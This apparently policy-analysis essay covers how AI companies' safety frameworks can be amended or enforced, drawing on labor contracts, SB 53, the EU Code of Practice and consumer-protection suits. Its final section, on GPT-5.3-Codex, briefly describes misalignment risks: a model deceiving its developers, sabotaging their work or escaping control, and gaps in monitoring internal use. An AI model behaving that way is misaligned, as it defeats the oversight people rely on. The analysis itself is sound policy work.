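Anthropic has so far done well against the goals in its roadmap. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as effective as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its bug bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal, set the deadline and judged the result, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be, but a missed deadline would have been easy to see.

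### Clauses tied to competitors

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also reserved the right to respond to rivals. The table uses their 2025 frameworks, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

| Framework | What can change the company's safeguards | Conditions on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Press the US government to regulate |
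| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals are careful | None needed, since these clauses raise the standard |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to severe risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
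| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | No specific steps |

OpenAI's clause is the most precise. An outsider could tell whether OpenAI had publicly acknowledged an adjustment, although the company itself decides whether the other conditions hold. Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption might depend on what others did. A company could use that wording to justify nearly any departure, since some developer will always have weaker protections.

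Under its current approach, Anthropic starts with a lower standard and raises it if other companies are careful, whereas OpenAI starts with a higher standard and lowers it if they are careless. Both approaches could lead to the same safeguards, but they differ when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is most of the time. OpenAI must keep its safeguards until it has confirmed a change in rivals' conduct, while Anthropic doesn't have to add any until it has strong evidence that rivals are careful. A clause that lowers the standard on proof of a rival's conduct is therefore usually safer, provided the company has to publish the proof.

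### What limits on amendment could change

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Nobody outside the company has to agree. The company must log the changes and publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it does not have to give advance notice.

Anthropic revised the threshold for AI-accelerated progress on 8 July, and the August report assessed the company's models as of 15 July. A 30-day notice period would have kept the old definition in force for that report. The revision may well have been an improvement, and Anthropic explained it, but a company shouldn't be able to change a threshold a week before measuring itself against it.

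Published reasons help outsiders judge whether a company changed a rule because it had learned something or because the promise had become inconvenient. Anthropic gave its reasons at length in February, and Williams and Freund changed their minds partly because of them. SaferAI found that other companies have weakened their frameworks without clear explanation. Even under the 30-day rule in California's law, the public learns of a change only after it has happened.

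A delay would be more effective than notice if the old rule still governed models already in training. The company could then relax its rules for the next model but not for the one about to breach them. The delay should apply only to changes that weaken a safeguard, since there's no reason to hold up a stronger one. Somebody would have to decide which changes count as weakening, and that can be hard. Anthropic, for example, presented the July revision as a clarification of what the threshold was meant to capture.

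Requiring consent from outside the company would be the strongest limit, but it might not have saved the pause. A panel of people who thought like Williams and Freund would probably have approved version 3.0, perhaps after obtaining the staffing commitments they wanted. At Anthropic, the Trust is an obvious candidate to give this consent, since the board already has to consult it. However, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

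The drawback of all these limits is that a company that cannot easily withdraw a promise will make fewer promises, or vaguer ones. Anthropic might never have offered to pause in 2023 if changing its mind had required an outsider's permission. It might instead have offered the narrower conditional promise it arrived at in 2026, and nobody would have planned around the broader one.

A company that promises 90 days' notice of any change to its safety policy could first delete the notice clause and then change everything else the same day. To prevent this, the clause has to cover changes to itself. Even then, a board could ignore it and accept the criticism, unless someone outside the company had the power to enforce the old text.

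## How labor campaigns turned demands into binding terms

Workers have long struggled to make an employer keep a promise it would rather drop. Their campaigns usually start with a demand short enough for a placard. Some end with a petition, which the employer may grant or ignore. Others end with a contract that lets an outsider order a company to pay compensation, remove a machine or repair a building.

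### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. That April, employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war", in a letter that Global News printed. The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* reported more than 3,100 signatures. The signers wanted Google to leave the project and announce that it would never "build warfare technology".

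Google partly granted both requests. On 1 June it told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, though it continued the work until then. On 7 June it published its AI Principles, which ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that Google would also refuse projects "likely to cause overall harm".

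The pledge was narrower than the demand, and Google could probably have done the Maven work without breaching it. Software that picks out vehicles in a video has many uses, so its principal purpose need not be to cause injury, even if an officer later uses the results to choose a target.

The employees had some leverage. About a dozen resigned, and Google was competing for AI researchers who could easily find other jobs. Giving way also cost Google little, since the initial contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, although managers had hoped for much more. The petition changed Google's conduct, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

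On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. It promised instead to use human oversight and to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Nobody outside Google had a right to object. A petition can work well for a single act, such as letting a contract expire, because employees can see whether it happened. But a promise meant to last for years needs someone who can act if the company later abandons it.

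### "We Will Not Be Divided"

On 27 February 2026, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter backing Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar later put the number at nearly 1,000. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the signers wanted both companies' leaders to "stand together to continue to refuse" permission for these uses.

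The signers thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. They wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", and meant the letter to show where they stood. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* describes a separate letter in which more than 100 Google AI employees asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same two limits.

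OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon almost immediately. Altman said the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If so, OpenAI kept limits close to those the signers wanted but abandoned the joint refusal they had asked for. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter Against Pentagon* reports that two OpenAI researchers publicly criticised the deal. The letter may have strengthened OpenAI's position in the talks, but it gave employees no say over the terms and no way to check whether the military obeyed them.

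Google employees also tried a simpler demand. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports that more than 560 of them asked Pichai to refuse all classified work, because harmful uses could occur without their knowledge. Google was reportedly close to signing a contract for such work at the time. Employees would have trouble finding out whether a model on a classified network was helping with mass surveillance, but they might well learn that a classified contract existed. The broader ban would therefore have been easier to check, though Google would also have lost more business.

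### From "no automation" to a dockworkers' contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts. During a strike in October 2024, its president, Harold Daggett, called for "absolute airtight language that there will be no automation or semi-automation" (Brice, 2024, *The dockworkers' strike ends for now*). The union's contract already restricted both.

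The ILA's 2018 *Master Contract* banned fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery "devoid of human interaction". Employers could introduce semi-automated equipment only after both sides agreed on staffing and worker protections. The negotiators did not define "semi-automated".

In June 2024 the union accused APM Terminals and its parent company, Maersk, of breaking these terms by using an automatic gate in Mobile, Alabama, to process trucks without union labor. It called this a "clear violation" (ILA, 2024). The companies replied that they were in full compliance, according to Transport Topics' *Dockworkers at Ports From Boston to Houston Halt Labor Talks*.

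The definition could support either side. If a truck driver types a booking number into a machine, or an office clerk handles trucks the system rejects, a lawyer could argue that the gate is not "devoid of human interaction". But the gate might then count as semi-automated technology, which needed the union's agreement. In their brief public statement, the companies did not explain which reading they relied on.

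The union cancelled talks on the next contract over the gate. S&P Global (2024) nevertheless expected wages to decide the outcome. It was partly right, since the three-day strike ended with a deal on pay but left automation unsettled. Talks broke down again in November when, according to ILA (2024), employers proposed semi-automation after promising not to. President-elect Trump publicly backed the union's position in December, and the two sides reached a deal in January. Members ratified it on 25 February 2025 (Progressive Railroading, *Longshoremen ratify 6-year contract with USMX*, 2025), and the parties signed it on 11 March (Federal Maritime Commission, *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement*).

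The new text, USMX's *Master Contract*, runs until September 2030. USMX is the United States Maritime Alliance, which bargains for the employers.

| Subject | 2018 contract | 2025 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | No such terminals or equipment | No such terminals or container-handling equipment |
| Other new technology | Semi-automation only once both sides agree on staffing and protections | Only once both sides agree, or at the end of a set procedure |
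| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | No specific rule | None allowed |
| Last step in a deadlock | An industry adviser joins a panel of four | An arbitrator makes a binding decision |
| Checks on technology in use | No specific rule | The union can demand an audit |
| Penalty specific to technology | None | $10,000 a day, and in some cases a right to stop work |

The 2025 contract is more enforceable but in some ways less strict. The ban on full automation now covers only equipment that handles containers, so it may not cover a gate that just checks in trucks. California Insider's *Automation Could Make or Break New US Port Strike Agreement* had listed gates among what the union wanted to ban. An automatic gate would still count as new technology, so an employer would have to go through the procedure before buying one.

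The procedure also changed in the employers' favor. In 2018 the negotiators did not specify what would happen if the adviser and the panel failed to agree. Semi-automation required both sides' agreement, so the union could argue that a deadlock blocked it. Under the new contract, an arbitrator can approve the technology over the union's objection. In effect, the union gave up a possible veto in exchange for arbitration, along with audits and penalties it can use if an employer skips the procedure.

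This falls short of "no automation or semi-automation", yet members ratified it. The contract raises the top hourly rate by 62% over its term, from $39 to $63, which presumably helped. The employers also expected something in return. *A Message from ILA International Executive Vice President Dennis A. Daggett* told members that the union had used studies to persuade employers to invest in people instead of robots, and that carrying out the contract would involve a focus on absenteeism and productivity.

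The West Coast union made a different bargain. Brice traces it to 1960, when the union let employers bring in machines in return for retirement and other benefits. PMA, the employers' association there, says employers gained the right to automate whole terminals in 2008 and that an arbitrator has upheld it. Clear terms and an arbitrator therefore protect whichever side won those terms in bargaining.

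### How a complaint becomes an order

Most disputes under the 2025 dockworkers' contract follow the same route:

1. The union or an employer files a grievance. A local committee of three people from each side must hear it within 30 days and decide within another ten. If the committee misses the hearing deadline without an agreed extension, the side that complained wins.
2. Either side can appeal within 20 days, unless the local decision was unanimous. The appeal goes to a committee with 16 members from each side, which decides by majority vote.
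3. If that committee deadlocks, the case goes to an arbitrator from a panel chosen in advance. The parties draw the arbitrators' names by lottery, so neither can pick a friendly one for a particular case.
4. The losing side must comply. If an employer defies a final ruling by one of the committees, the union may refuse to work for it until it obeys, despite the contract's general ban on strikes.

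Because both committees have equal numbers of members from each side, neither side can win a vote without persuading somebody on the other. The threat of arbitration encourages them to settle, since an outsider is unlikely to accept an unreasonable position. In an urgent case, the union's president or the head of USMX can skip most of these steps. The arbitrator must then start a hearing within 24 hours of receiving notice, and normally rules at the end of it. US courts will usually enforce a labor arbitrator's award without reconsidering who was right.

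Negotiations over new technology follow a separate timetable. An employer must notify the union before buying the equipment, and local negotiators then have 120 days to agree on how to introduce it. If they fail, a national committee has 30 days to resolve the remaining issues. Anything still unresolved goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must decide within 30 days of the end of the hearing.

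The union can later demand an audit to see whether the equipment works as the employer described. The two sides choose the auditor together. If the auditor finds a violation, the employer owes $10,000 a day to a fund that supplements dockworkers' pay. The contract does not specify when the count of days starts, which could be worth a lot of money in a long dispute.

The payment of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, might not deter a large terminal by itself. At the top rate of $54 an hour from October 2026, a dockworker who works 2,000 hours earns $108,000 before overtime and benefits, so the payment equals the basic wages of about 34 people. A terminal that could replace 100 people might accept the cost. However, the union may withhold labor from an operator that violates the technology rules and refuses to acknowledge the violation, and a terminal that cannot unload ships loses far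 more than $10,000 a day.

### The writers' rules on AI

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents Hollywood's screenwriters, struck for 148 days in 2023 (WGA, 2023). The union had three main demands on AI, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, and the final contract met them to different degrees.

| Demand | What the contract provided |
|---|---|
| AI cannot write or rewrite literary material | AI text does not count as literary material, but a studio may still ask a writer to rewrite it |
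| AI output cannot be source material | AI text that is new to the public cannot reduce a writer's credit |
| Studios cannot use writers' work to train AI | No ban: both sides reserved their legal rights |

The 2023 Hollywood writers' agreement protects writers mainly through pay rules, though *AI can't write* was a good slogan. In one example from the contract text, reproduced in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023), a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite. The studio must disclose that AI generated it and pay at least the minimum fee for a complete screenplay, plus a supplement due when a writer starts from nothing. Studios can still use AI under these terms, but calling the job a rewrite doesn't let them pay the writer less.

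In its summary, the union keeps the slogan and tells members that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material". An arbitrator would apply the longer contract text, which lets a studio generate as many draft screenplays with AI as it likes. The summary is defensible because the contract doesn't count anything AI writes as literary material, but some members may have thought they had won a ban.

The contract also bars studios from requiring writers to write with a program such as ChatGPT. A writer can easily tell when a studio breaks that rule. The duty to disclose AI text is harder to enforce because a writer who receives an outline may have no way of knowing that a machine produced it. Studios must meet with the union at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss their use of AI. The union has met individually with every major studio, according to its magazine, Written By.

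The 2026 renewal kept the 2023 terms and added a duty to give notice of some AI training licenses. Under the contract language in WGA (2026), a studio must notify the union if it is paid to license writers' work to an unaffiliated company for training a commercial AI system that the public can use. The union can then ask for a meeting about the license, "including remuneration, if any". The words "if any" mean that writers could receive nothing. A studio need not give notice if it trains its own system or licenses scripts to a sister company.

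The union may have gained little on training because it wanted other things more. In its summary of the renewal, WGA (2026) calls the health fund a key focus of the talks and expects at least $321 million in extra contributions to it. A union has limited bargaining power, and members who need health insurance may reasonably put it ahead of an AI clause.

The Guild expects enforcement to take work. The renewal revised the lists of arbitrators who hear disputes and lets each side start a grievance by email. In a statement published by WGA, Tom Fontana, president of the Guild's eastern branch, called enforcing the contract the union's "core work." WGAW promises members strong enforcement of the AI rules in its guide *Know Your Rights*, updated in November 2026.

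### Wal-Mart's code of conduct

Factory workers who make goods for foreign retailers rarely have contracts with those retailers, which have the most power over their working conditions. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), employees of suppliers in China, Bangladesh and three other countries tried to enforce Wal-Mart's contracts with their employers.

Wal-Mart's supply contracts included a code of conduct that required suppliers to obey local laws on matters such as pay, hours and child labor. Under the code, Wal-Mart would monitor compliance through steps such as factory inspections, and could cancel the orders of a supplier that failed to comply. The workers alleged that Wal-Mart knew about abuses and had not monitored the factories properly. They argued that it had promised to do so, and that the promise was for their benefit.

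A US federal appeals court disagreed and upheld the dismissal of the case. The inspection passage was headed "Right of Inspection" and set out consequences for a supplier that broke the rules, but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. The court therefore concluded that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect but had not taken on a duty to do so, which left the workers with no promise of monitoring to enforce.

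Wal-Mart's supplier code was legally binding, and much of it was fairly precise, but the suppliers owed their obligations to Wal-Mart. If Wal-Mart chose to overlook a violation, nobody else could use the code to make it act. An AI company could similarly reserve a right to audit how its customers use a model. The public might take this as a promise to prevent misuse, but a victim of misuse would have trouble relying on it in court.

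### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, dozens of clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered over 1,600 factories.

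Brands rushed to sign because their labels were turning up in the rubble, not because of the agreement's wording. Labor groups had been offering them a similar binding agreement since about 2011, and only two companies, PVH and Tchibo, had signed it by the time of the collapse. The text that brands signed afterward was no vaguer than the earlier one.

The brands promised to pay for independent inspectors, who would publish their reports. They had to require suppliers to make the repairs on schedule, and had to stop buying from any that refused. They also had to use prices, loans or other means to make sure factories could afford the work. One loophole was that the promise to keep up orders from Bangladesh for two years applied only while the business remained commercially viable.

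A union that thought a brand was breaking its commitments could complain to a steering committee, which had equal numbers of union and brand representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then take the case to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

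Walmart and Gap refused to sign the Bangladesh Accord. Gap said it was ready to join if the brands changed the way courts would resolve disputes, and it wanted public expulsion to be the worst penalty for a breach. Gap therefore objected mainly to how the agreement would be enforced, not to its detailed safety requirements. In July 2013 the two companies and other North American retailers formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which also inspected factories and required repairs. Unions were not parties to the Alliance's agreement, so they could not take a member to arbitration.

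The repair figures do not clearly favor the Accord. At the end of its first five years, in 2018, it reported that factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections. The Alliance, which covered fewer than half as many factories, reported 93% when it closed that December. Both figures are self-reported, and each program cut off factories that refused to make repairs, which raised its average. Many factories also supplied brands in both groups, so the Alliance may have benefited from the Accord's pressure. Still, buyers could evidently get many repairs done by threatening to take their orders elsewhere, even when unions had no power to sue the buyers.

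Arbitration made more difference when a brand, rather than a factory, was at fault. In 2016 the union federations brought two cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, alleging that two brands had failed to make suppliers meet repair deadlines and had failed to help them pay for the work. The arbitrators allowed the cases to proceed, and both brands settled. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories. That averages about $13,000 per factory, which would cover only part of a large repair.

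The brands' names stayed secret, so public shame can't have been the main reason they paid. Workers who sued Wal-Mart had lost at the first stage because the company owed them no duty, whereas these brands had promised the unions in writing to act.

### Slogans and contracts

The cases differ more in who could judge a breach than in how catchy the original demand was.

| Case | Who could judge a breach | What made a breach costly |
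|---|---|---|
| Google's weapons pledge | Google | Resignations and bad publicity |
| Dockworkers' contract | Arbitrators, with help from an auditor | Daily payments and strikes |
| Writers' contract | Arbitrators | Orders to pay, and a possible strike at renewal |
| Wal-Mart's code | Wal-Mart | Suppliers could lose orders, but Wal-Mart lost nothing under the code |
| Bangladesh Accord | Arbitrators | Awards that courts could enforce against brands, and lost orders for factories |

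The slogans "No automation" and "AI can't write" summed up why dockworkers and writers were on strike. Neither slogan had to be precise enough for an arbitrator to apply, because negotiators wrote the detailed contract terms later. Members then voted on the whole package, including the pay rise.

Added clauses are less likely to drive supporters away from a union contract than from an open letter, because a union member who dislikes one clause must either accept the whole package or vote against it, and is still covered by the contract if it passes. A union can therefore recruit people with a slogan and add the detail later without losing them one by one. The risk is that negotiators trade away something members thought the slogan had promised, as the dockworkers' negotiators arguably did with semi-automation.

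Workers occasionally strike over a clause itself. Brice describes how nearly 500,000 US steelworkers struck in 1959 when companies tried to remove a clause requiring employers to be open about new machinery that would cut jobs or hours. Few of the strikers could have recited the clause, but they knew what it did for them, and they stayed out for months and kept it.

### What AI employees have and lack

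AI researchers can be hard to replace, and they have used that as leverage. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the threat was credible, and Altman returned within days. The demand was simple and precise, so anyone could tell whether the company had met it.

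The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023 might not do the same over safety. Many owned a stake in the company that could have lost much of its value if OpenAI had collapsed, so their financial interests supported their demand. Delaying a release for safety would probably cost them money, whereas dockworkers who opposed automation were protecting their own jobs, which made it easier for them to give up pay during a strike.

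US labor law is another obstacle. Employers must bargain with a recognized union over pay, hours and working conditions. They can usually refuse to bargain over which products to sell or which customers to serve, and a union may not lawfully refuse a contract to win concessions on those subjects. Automation on the docks and AI in writers' rooms directly affect union members' work, but a threshold for halting a training run looks more like a decision about products. Many senior researchers also manage people, and US law does not protect managers' right to organize.

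No leading AI company is known to have signed a collective agreement on when it may train or release a model. Without one, employees have no grievance committee or arbitrator and risk losing their jobs if they protest. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a 2024 letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks.

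Unlike outsiders, AI employees can see some of what happens inside the company. A union could use this by asking for safety terms that are also working conditions. Following the example of the writers' rule against making anyone use ChatGPT, a company might promise not to require anyone, as a condition of employment, to work on releasing a model before the named evaluator has delivered a report. An engineer would know whether the report existed, and an arbitrator could decide the case without judging whether the model was safe. The company could still find volunteers, so such a term would be more likely to slow a careless release than to prevent it.

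Buyers might be better placed than employees to demand stronger terms, as the brands were with garment factories. A large customer could refuse to buy from any developer that did not let in an inspector. But the brands acted together after a disaster, under pressure from unions and the public. A customer that acts alone may end up with a worse model than its rivals use.

Employees may also lose leverage over time. If AI companies automate much of their research, as the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* feared, a strike by researchers would matter less. Employees probably have a better chance of winning binding terms before that happens.

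### Why successful campaigns are over-represented

People who look for lessons from labor campaigns mostly find the ones that worked, because a successful campaign leaves a contract, an arbitration record or at least a company announcement that later campaigners cite, while a failed one often leaves only a news story. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI* (Paoli, 2025) describes a letter with perhaps a third as many signers as the Maven petition, but the letter is far less likely to appear in a history of tech activism unless Amazon changes course.

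Selective coverage by historians can make labor campaigns look much more successful than they were. If 20 of 200 campaigns succeed, and historians write about 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, readers will hear of 16 successes and 18 failures. The success rate will look like 47% when it is 10%.

Whether a campaign counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. The Maven campaign was a clear success in June 2018, but less so after February 2025. Elevator operators resisted automatic elevators for about 50 years, by Brice's account, and their 1945 strike shut down New York City, but hardly anyone does the job now. The dockworkers' current ban on full automation expires in 2030, when employers can ask to remove it.

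The cases here are also unusual because the ILA could close ports from Maine to Texas, and the Accord followed one of the deadliest industrial disasters in history. A fairer test of whether binding terms work would start with every group of workers that made a similar demand in a given year, including those nobody wrote about, and follow them for a decade.

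## How pledges acquire legal force

An AI safety pledge can acquire legal force after a company publishes it, even though nobody can take a broken pledge to an arbitrator, as a dockworkers' union can with its contract. A legislature can order the company to keep the pledge, a regulator can use it to judge whether the company obeys a broader law, or a court can find that the pledge misled customers or investors.

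| Route | Who may act | What they must show | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Attorney General | The company broke its own framework, failed to publish or report something, or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk | In force since January, with no announced court ruling |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The European Commission | The company breached the Act's duties | Fines possible since 2 August |
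| Federal consumer law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them | Inquiry open, no announced finding |
| California consumer law | The Attorney General, among others | Roughly the same | Suit against OpenAI pending since 16 November |
| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A statement misled investors about something important, and in most fraud cases the company knew or was reckless | No known ruling on an AI safety framework |

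### California's SB 53

Under SB 53, a company's own safety policy works almost like a regulation. A frontier model developer with annual revenue above $500 million must describe how it approaches ten subjects. In AGORA's copy of the law, these include risk thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks from using models internally. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but must then follow its own policy.

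Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's penalties, so a critic who spots a breach can do little more than complain. The law does make the Attorney General more likely to hear from insiders, because it bars developers from retaliating when employees who assess or manage the most serious risks report a violation. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments removed contractors from this protection and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

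Nobody yet knows how a court would count violations. If a company leaves a required safeguard off one model for 60 days, that might be one violation or 60. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, and the vague wording they found in most frameworks makes this harder to settle.

SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, so a false claim about bias would normally fall outside the ban. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Because the exemption covers only statements, a company that honestly misread its own framework could use it to defend a claim that it had complied, but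 apparently not the failure to comply.

The law's future is uncertain because federal law could preempt it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended preempting state AI laws without proposing a federal requirement for safety frameworks. California has meanwhile been preparing to enforce its rules. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability program.

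### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties briefly and in general terms. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, adds the detail. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it meets the Act's duties, while one that does not must show this another way.

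The Code's safety chapter covers much more than SB 53's list of subjects. Signers must address four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also define measurable risk tiers and send a first report of a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on this chapter, with placeholders for the many choices that companies still make themselves, including how much risk to accept.

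Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. An investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

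### Misleading statements and puffery

US deception law can penalize a company whose safety promises mislead people, though it doesn't require a company to make any. The factory workers in *Doe v. Wal-Mart* lost because they couldn't show that the company owed them a contractual duty, but a regulator bringing a deception case doesn't have to show one. The regulator's harder task is often to show that the statement was definite enough to mislead.

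In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued the health insurer Cigna after the US government barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious compliance failures. Cigna had told investors that it had policies and procedures for following the rules and expected to keep spending significant resources on compliance. Its published code of ethics also stressed integrity. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. It treated the code as puffery, meaning praise or reassurance too general for a reasonable person to rely on. Cigna's statements about compliance came with warnings that the rules were complicated and changing, so the court thought investors should not have read the statements as a guarantee.

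Courts have good reason to be strict about lawsuits based on a company's claims to value integrity or have compliance procedures. Almost every large company makes such claims, so if they were enough for a lawsuit, investors could turn nearly any regulatory violation into a securities fraud case. It is also hard to know what would make "we are committed to integrity" false.

The same court had reached a different result in *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014). JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels, had described its pollution-control equipment and the teams that monitored it around the clock. Investors alleged that the equipment was failing to prevent serious pollution at the time. The court let the case proceed because such a specific description could reassure investors that the measures were working.

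An AI company that writes "we take safety seriously" is therefore in much the same position as Cigna. One that writes "an outside team tests every model before release" is closer to JinkoSolar, because a single untested model would make the sentence false.

A broken promise isn't necessarily deceptive, even if it was precise. A plaintiff usually has to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that it went on presenting the promise as current after abandoning it. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power would be a difficult case for that reason. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can generally sue the company over a material falsehood in the registration documents without proving that it meant to deceive anyone.

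### The FTC inquiry and California's lawsuit

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC uses subpoenas to find out whether anyone has broken the law, and it has not announced that either company has.

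If the FTC found deception, the immediate penalty might be small, because the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can, however, obtain an order that forbids the company to mislead people again, and seek fines if the company breaches the order. Facebook's voluntary privacy promises became enforceable in this way. The company agreed to such an order over those promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

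California moved faster against OpenAI. Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in August 2026 and served a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November. Its complaint accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The state contends that poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

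No court has ruled on these allegations. Only the deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public. Public nuisance is a claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, so a company could be found liable for it without having made a promise.

General consumer law can also produce larger penalties than SB 53. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The court counted more than 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

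### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new law by leaving out safeguards that the framework required.

The missing safeguards were against misalignment, meaning that the model itself might deceive its developers, sabotage their work or escape their control. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Four passages in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bear on the dispute:

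| Passage | Wording | Reading it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber capability | Requires misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | Midas Project |
| Risks from High cyber capability | Describes models escaping control "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI |
| Response to long-range autonomy | Requires a misalignment report if a model is High in any tracked category | Either |
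| Ways to show that a misaligned model is safe | Lists a lack of autonomous capability as one possible argument | Partly OpenAI |

The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better, because OpenAI included the autonomy condition in its explanation of the risk but not in the duty, where it could easily have added it. But OpenAI's reading makes more sense given the duty's purpose, since a model that cannot act alone for long is unlikely to sabotage a company.

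The last passage suggests a compromise that got little attention in the dispute. Even if the framework required misalignment safeguards, OpenAI could have tried to meet the requirement by documenting that the model lacked autonomy. But that would have required good evidence, which OpenAI lacked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the company had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also concedes that the company's monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report the framework describes.

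The results in the system card were mixed. OpenAI thought the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but when it could not measure autonomy well, it proceeded as if the model lacked it.

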